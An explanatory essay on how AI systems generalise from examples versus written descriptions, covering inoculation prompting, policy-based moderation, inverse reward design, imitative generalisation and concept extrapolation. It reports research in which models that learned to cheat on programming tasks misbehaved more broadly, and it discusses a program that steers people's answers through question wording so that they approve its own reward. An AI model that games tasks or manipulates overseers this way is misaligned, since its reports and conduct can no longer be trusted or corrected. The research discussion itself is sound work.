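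Later that year, Anthropic researchers applied the idea to cheating. They found that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. Telling a model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks prevented much of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated on them. The actions and rewards were much the same, but a tendency to break rules was no longer the best explanation of them, because cheating was now allowed.

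Betley and colleagues expect inoculation to help with examples like theirs, but they did not test it. They also point out that engineers have to know which generalisation they want to prevent. An engineer who has seen a model mention the telegraph can easily write the Victorian instruction, but one who has seen only the list of 208 bird names might worry that the model would become worse at naming birds, and write an instruction about that instead.

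### Whether the content of an explanation matters

Explanations might help simply because they give a model more text to train on. Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Regularization Through Reasoning*. They had larger language models score conversations for how natural, complete and relevant the replies were, and explain each score. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to produce either the score alone or the score with an explanation.

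Training with explanations improved the results on all 18 combinations of dataset and quality. For instance, on 500 conversations that experts had rated for naturalness, the average squared error fell from 0.0175 to 0.0117 for models trained on a mixture of datasets. With a few exceptions, the models trained with explanations also did better on kinds of conversation they had not trained on.

The researchers then replaced the explanations with random words. Words from a dictionary gave little or no benefit, and slightly worsened the results on several datasets. Words chosen at random from the real explanations, regardless of the score and in a meaningless order, did help, but less than the real explanations.

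Adding text is therefore not enough by itself, and coherent content adds some benefit. Shah and colleagues suggest that the jumbled words help by acting as noise that stops the model from memorising the scores. But a list such as "robotic, repetitive, tone" may also indicate which aspects of the conversation are relevant, which would make it a crude description. The same models supplied the explanations and the scores, so this experiment can't show whether an explanation helps when the labels come from another source.

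The cheese and Charter experiments provide a cleaner check. Both groups of models were trained on similar amounts of text in similar formats, and Baines and colleagues generated the two sets of documents from the same plan. The models still generalised in opposite directions, so the amount of text cannot explain which direction each one took.

### A thousand labels or a written policy

Companies that moderate messages can likewise train a classifier on labelled examples, or give a language model a written policy and ask whether each message breaks it. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models designed for the second method. The models read the policy along with each message, so a company can change the policy without retraining them.

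Under a policy against "repeated unwanted contact by any means", the one-cent bank transfers count as harassment. The company's thousand harassment reports don't determine whether they do. The policy is also easier to correct. If managers decide that the transfers should not count, they can add a sentence to the policy, but to correct the classifier they would need to find or invent suitable examples and retrain it.

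When OpenAI released the models, it acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still outperform a model reasoning from a policy. People often recognise cases more reliably than they can describe them. A moderator may know from how similar jokes have ended that a particular joke is a threat, yet be unable to write a rule that separates it from harmless ones. If the new messages resemble the old ones, a large set of such judgments may well be a better guide than a written policy.

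Trained classifiers can pick up accidental features of their examples, such as whether a message was sent after midnight. A model given a policy is less prone to that problem, but it can misread the policy or reason its way around it, as Li's models sometimes did with bare rules. A sensible company would probably write the policy, have people label difficult cases, and examine any case where the label and the policy conflict. The label may be wrong, or the policy may not express what the company wanted.

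### Does a description only move the question?

One might object that a policy doesn't solve the problem in principle, because people and models learn its words from a finite number of uses. Someone who doubts that 1,000 photographs determine the meaning of "cow" can raise the same doubt about "animal" in the note, much as Kripke's sceptic did about "count".

Logically, no note can rule out every deviant reading of itself. But the words in the note, unlike the photographs, have a history of use. A model's training data includes "animal" in many sentences about creatures in barns, on beaches and at sea. To take the note as meaning Pasture, the model would need a reading of "animal" that fits all those sentences and departs from the ordinary meaning only here. The note connects a small set of labels to words with far more evidence behind them, which a word invented for the policy would lack.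 Goodman gave well-entrenched words priority for the same reason.

If the objection described a practical problem, we would expect models to misunderstand descriptions of new rules. Baines and colleagues tested something close to this. In one experiment, their fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the Charter's seven clauses, and the other two appeared only in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air applied those two clauses 53% of the time after reading the documents and 19% without them. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank further when the documents contained only general descriptions of the two clauses, without worked examples.

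Baines and colleagues got a worse result with Python 4, an invented programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". Fine-tuning demonstrated four of its rules, while four others appeared only in the documents. The models became better at the demonstrated rules but less likely to follow the others. Perhaps they learned from hundreds of programs without those features that the features were optional, though the researchers found the result surprising.

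The models often seem to have understood the Charter's words and still failed to follow it, so these failures do not look like Kripke's problem. They could discuss the Charter's clauses, including those missing from the fine-tuning examples. In the experiment with rewards, some quoted the Charter word for word in their reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether these models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them.

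In some ordinary cases, a description doesn't settle which choice is right. For example, a printer may be cheap but need expensive ink. The model that learned to prefer affordable things will still choose for or against it, but "affordable" could refer to the purchase price or to the cost over five years, and the person who wrote the spec may never have considered which.

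## Adding examples, asking questions and abstaining

If the person who wrote the spec is available, one can ask them whether "affordable" covers a cheap printer with expensive ink. The answer adds only one labelled case, but that case is more informative than another thousand photographs of cows on grass because the remaining rules classify it differently.

### Ten questions for 1,024 rules

Suppose a company counts unwanted messages as harassment once someone has sent $n$ of them to the same person, and we know only that $n$ is between 1 and 1,024. We ask the managers whether 512 messages would count. "Yes" means $n$ is at most 512 and "no" means it is larger, so either answer removes half of the possible rules. If each further question halves the remaining rules, ten answers leave one, since $2^{10}=1{,}024$. Nine would not be enough, because nine answers have only 512 possible patterns.

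The procedure needs a list of candidate rules and someone who can answer its questions, and it returns the candidate that fits the answers. It is slow if no question splits the list evenly. If the candidates are "every emerald is green" and 1,023 variants with one exception each, it can take 1,023 questions, because each answer of "green" rules out only one variant. The rule is hard to teach for the same reason.

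A worse failure occurs if the intended rule was never on the list. Perhaps the managers object to contact that goes on for at least 50 days, but they picture one message a day, and their ten answers leave the rule "at least 50 messages". Under that rule, 60 messages in one afternoon are harassment and 26 weekly letters over six months are not. The managers would judge both cases the other way.

The managers' answers don't reveal this mistake. Each question divides the remaining rules, so at least one rule is left whatever the managers reply. To discover the mistake, we would have to ask about cases for which the remaining rule already gives an answer, and describe them by more than the number of messages.

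### Training predictors to disagree

A neural network does not come with a list of candidate rules, and training it twice may produce the same shortcut both times. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a way to deliberately produce rival rules, which requires labelled data and unlabelled data from the setting where people will use the network.

1. Build a network with several outputs, called heads, that share most of their parameters. Each head makes its own prediction.
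2. Train every head to match the labels.
3. At the same time, train the heads to make unrelated predictions on the unlabelled data.
4. Find the unlabelled cases on which the heads differ most, and ask a person to label a few.
5. Keep the head that gets the most of these right.

Step 3 asks for unrelated predictions because a head could disagree with another on everything by reversing its answers, and both would then use the same feature. Lee and colleagues instead penalise mutual information, which measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's:

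$$I(\hat y_1,\hat y_2)=\sum_{\hat y_1,\hat y_2}p(\hat y_1,\hat y_2)\log_2\frac{p(\hat y_1,\hat y_2)}{p(\hat y_1)\,p(\hat y_2)}.$$

Suppose the unlabelled photographs show cows on grass, cows on beaches, horses on grass and horses on beaches, in equal numbers. Animal and Pasture each output "cow" for half the photographs and agree on half, so their mutual information is 0. Animal has 1 bit of mutual information with an exact copy of itself, and also 1 bit with its exact opposite.

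Lee and colleagues tested the method on pictures of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. In the labelled pictures the background always matched the bird, so the background alone predicted every label. These are the accuracies for whichever combination of bird and background each method handled worst:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.0% |
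| Two networks trained separately | 34.8% |
| The same two networks, choosing one with extra labels | 36.0% |
| Two heads trained to disagree, choosing one with extra labels | 82.4% |

The third row shows that extra labels hardly help if neither candidate is good. If one is, very few labels are needed to identify it. In another task, which paired a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, a single label was enough to identify the better head. A person could also choose without a new label by looking at a map of which part of the picture each head relied on.

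Choosing the cases matters as well. Lee and colleagues give a number of randomly chosen labels that is enough to select the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$m=\frac{2\left(\ln 2N+\ln(1/\delta)\right)}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. If Animal makes no errors on the new photographs and Pasture is wrong about 40% of them, then $\Delta=0.4$, and for $\delta=0.01$ the formula gives 75. One photograph of a cow on a beach would have settled it.

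The gains were much smaller on a problem that arose naturally. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain that doctors use to treat it, so a network can learn to detect drains instead of collapsed lungs. Among patients without a drain, the method raised a standard score from 0.717 to 0.737, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The heads can also all miss the intended rule, as the managers' list did. In one test, each image contained four small pictures, any of which predicted the label. Four heads learned to use the handwritten digit almost perfectly, but the best head for the hardest picture, a photograph, was only 53.4% accurate, when guessing would give 50%.

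Armstrong told Filan that working on such methods had taught him what the unlabelled data contribute. In his example of paired digits, unlabelled pictures of zeros above ones separate the top digit from the bottom digit as features, while pictures of digits cut in half separate other features. The unlabelled data therefore determine which rivals the method looks for, so no collection of photographs from before 2030 could lead it to separate Animal from Date.

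### A reward function as evidence about its author

An engineer who writes a reward function usually has a particular environment in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, so her reward function has no penalty for it. When the robot meets lava, it drives into it if it follows her reward function literally.

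They propose that the robot treat what Alice wrote as an observation about what she wants, and interpret it in the context where she wrote it. Their main assumption is that designers tend to choose reward functions that lead to behaviour they really would approve of *in the training environment*. Suppose a list of weights $w$ gives the true value of each kind of terrain. After the robot reads Alice's weights $\tilde w$, written for the training map $\tilde M$, its beliefs are

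$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto\frac{e^{\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average number of squares of each terrain that a robot would cross on the training map if it followed Alice's weights. The constant $\beta$ measures how good she is at writing reward functions, and $Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward function she could have written. The training map has no lava, so the weight for lava is multiplied by 0 in every term, and Alice's reward function doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava.

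Suppose the target is worth 20 and each square of dirt is worth −1. A short route crosses three squares of dirt and two of lava, and a long one crosses nine squares of dirt. The robot assigns equal probability to a square of lava being worth 0, −10 or +10.

| True value of lava | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 0, as Alice's reward function implies | 17 | 11 |
| −10 | −3 | 11 |
| +10 | 37 | 11 |

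A robot that takes Alice literally chooses the short route, and so does one that averages over the three possibilities, because the average is also 17. Uncertainty changes the robot's choice only if the robot is also cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the route with the best worst case, which here is the long one.

In the simulations, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. The cautious robot avoided the lava much more often than the literal one, even when it had no category for lava and only had 50 numbers describing each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

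If the unfamiliar squares hold gold, the cautious robot gives up 26 points by going round them, as the last row of the table shows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to doing better.

How cautious the robot is also depends on what it compares its options with. If standing still scores 0 whatever the true weights are, the robot moves only if moving scores above 0 under every set of weights it considers. Comparing routes with typical behaviour on the training map worked best in the researchers' tests, though they suspect the right comparison varies with the situation.

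The method fails if none of the candidate reward functions resembles the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider only weighted sums of features. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no weighted sum would come close to what Alice wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) is more flexible and requires only a prior over reward functions that the robot can approximately update, though someone still has to choose that prior.

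### Using people's sense of what is plausible

In 2020, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a way to take the prior from people instead of leaving it to a network's inductive bias. Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

In her example, a collection $D$ of labelled photographs shows many breeds of dog, and every husky is on snow. A second, unlabelled collection $D'$ includes huskies on grass. The people available know dogs in general but can't name the breeds. The procedure is as follows.

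1. Write candidate instructions $z$, such as "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf", covering all the breeds.
2. Ask people how plausible various instructions are, and train a model to predict their judgments.
3. Ask people how likely each label is for a given photograph if the instructions are correct, and train a model to predict that too.
4. Search for the instructions that maximise

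$$\log P(z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P(y\mid x,z),$$

where both probabilities are the ones people would give.

5. Give the winning instructions to people, have them label a sample of $D'$, and train a network on those labels.

"A husky is any picture whose bottom half is mostly white" fits the labels in $D$ as well as the sensible instruction does, so the sums are equal. The choice then depends on the first term, which favours the sensible instruction because people find it far more plausible. The final network trains on examples from $D'$ and is used on $D'$, so people, rather than the network, have generalised from snow to grass. Unlike with a written policy, nobody has to know the right instructions in advance.

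Barnes calls this "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". Searching over long texts is difficult because text, unlike a network's parameters, cannot be improved by small numerical steps. Some knowledge may also be nearly impossible to write down. People learn to recognise a dog breed more easily from examples than from a description, and Barnes doubts that people could follow instructions about how proteins fold.

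She considers replacing the text with a neural network whose parts have labels, such as "this neuron detects dog ears". However, somebody could label the part that detects snow "husky", and the network would fit the data just as well. To catch the mistake, people would have to notice that ears and fur made no difference to that part. Christiano later came to think that useful instructions would need to be about as large as the network they replace, which might only restate the problem.

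People are also bad at assigning probabilities to complicated claims about the world. Barnes's procedure makes this easier by having them judge only which of two instructions is more plausible. But their comparisons are only as good as their intuitions, and people have good intuitions about dogs mainly because they have seen so many dogs.

Even if all this worked, the guarantee would cover only average performance. One reader described a network that trains on $N$ questions, answers $10N$ more after deployment, and gives a disastrous answer with probability $1/(10N)$ each time. The chance of seeing a disaster in training is about 10%, and the chance of one after deployment is about 63%. Christiano agreed that his proposal does not deal with failures this rare.

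### When features come apart

All these procedures work better if a program can detect when it has reached a case that its examples did not settle. In Armstrong's account, such cases arise because most words name a bundle of features that usually occur together but can separate. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short introduction that Armstrong co-wrote, gives the example of death. Before the 20th century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain always followed. A police robot with that definition would now arrest heart surgeons for stopping patients' hearts during operations. The paper calls this separation of features model splintering. It uses concept extrapolation to mean extending a concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

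In *Reward splintering for AI design*, Armstrong applies this to a program that earns a reward when people click "I'm happy with that interaction" and loses one when they click "I'm disappointed". The program later learns to detect smiles, which turn out to match the clicks almost perfectly. The reward could now depend on either feature, but the difference matters only when the two don't match, such as when smiling people leave without answering the survey or bored people click at random.

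Armstrong suggests that the program detect this by comparing candidate rewards $R_i$, each with a weight $p_i$ that is higher the simpler it is and the better it fits the labels. Let $V(R)$ be the most reward the program could expect to earn according to $R$. One way to write his measure is

$$\sum_i p_iV(R_i)-V\Big(\sum_i p_iR_i\Big).$$

This is zero if a single policy is best by every candidate's standard, and grows as the candidates demand different things. For example, the program might have three options, with smiles and clicks as equally weighted candidates:

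| Option | Smiles | Clicks | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell jokes | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Pester people to click | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Solve their problems | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Either reward could reach 10 on its own, but no option gives their mixture more than 5.5, so the measure is 4.5. Once the measure passes a threshold, the program can become conservative, for instance by maximising the lower of the two values, in which case it would solve people's problems. It can also ask people about the case that best separates the candidate rewards.

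Filan objected that features are always separating, because the world keeps changing. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, gets longer almost every day, for example. "She wants a high bank balance" therefore has the grue-like rival "She wants a high balance until the blockchain reaches a certain length, and a low one afterwards". Past that length, a balance of $b$ has value $b$ under the first candidate and $-b$ under the second. A program that maximised the lower of the two values, $-|b|$, would keep her account empty.

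Armstrong accepted that splintering happens constantly and said that conservative mixing was only a placeholder for a better method. He would ignore a reversal when nothing relevant has changed, because a person who planned to empty her account on some date would probably have left signs of it. This is sensible, but someone must first decide which changes are relevant, and that is the same question Goodman raised.

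Asking people also has a weakness, because a program that can predict how a question's wording will affect the answer can choose its own reward and get people to approve it. Armstrong suggests labelling some questions as manipulative and training the program to avoid others like them. He concedes that "manipulative" can splinter as well, and that a powerful enough program could eventually get any answer using only questions that pass the test. One reader suggested having the questions chosen by a separate part of the program that does not share the goals behind its other decisions. This seems sensible, since the part that asks would gain nothing from a convenient answer.

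### Small, pale and a bit stupid

In 2026 Armstrong claimed that language models still lack the ability to notice such cases. He divides the human skill into recognising that something doesn't fit, picking out the features that matter, and reasoning about them. Models are good at the reasoning, he thinks, but depend on somebody else for the rest. (He hopes to build systems with the missing ability and perhaps sell them.)

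He tried a disguised version of the story about Diogenes on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this one isn't human, since he is small, pale and a bit stupid. The model replied that the fellow was human. It didn't ask whether he might be a plucked bird, although it recognised the similarity to the story of Plato and recommended using such a bird instead.

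The result is weak evidence because it is one answer to one prompt, and "fellow" usually does mean a person. Armstrong says the prompt was deliberately misleading, since models will meet misleading descriptions in use. But he did not report how many people would have thought of a chicken. One commenter objected that the people who watched Diogenes could see the bird, whereas the model had only a few words. A better test would mix misleading descriptions with honest ones and compare how often models and people asked for more detail.

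Armstrong replied that engineers could train a system to describe scenes, but it would fail elsewhere. His evidence is that self-driving cars still need human oversight. But driverless taxis carry passengers in some American cities and can contact remote staff when they cannot interpret a scene, so they arguably have a limited form of the ability he says is missing. Another commenter agreed that models generalise less well than people but thought many people exaggerate the difference, and suggested household robots as a harder test than most benchmarks. Armstrong remarked that both sides can treat the evidence as confirming their view. His claim is therefore hard to assess until someone specifies a result that would count against it.

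### What abstaining costs

A program that detects novel cases can refer them to a person instead of deciding. If a referral incurs a loss of $a$ and a wrong decision incurs a loss of $c$, the program should refer a case when the probability of an error is greater than $a/c$. Google DeepMind's model requested clarification about 1 + 1, although that probability was close to zero.

This is expensive when the cases that matter are rare, even with a good detector. Suppose a company checks 100,000 messages, of which 100 are novel in a way that matters. Its detector flags 95 of those, along with 4,995 ordinary messages (5% of them). Staff then review about 54 messages for every one that needed their attention. At one dollar each, the reviews cost 5,090 dollars. If the program would have misjudged half of the 95 and each mistake costs 50 dollars, the reviews prevent less than 2,400 dollars of harm.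 If each mistake cost 500 dollars, the reviews would be well worth the money.

A program that abstains only when its candidate rules disagree will not abstain when they all make the same mistake. If several classifier heads learned from labellers who mistook brown horses at dusk for cows, the heads may all confidently call the next such horse a cow.

Abstaining also has consequences. A car that stops because it doesn't recognise something may stop on a railway crossing. If the company's program can't classify the one-cent transfers, the bank must either deliver the messages or hold them while somebody decides.
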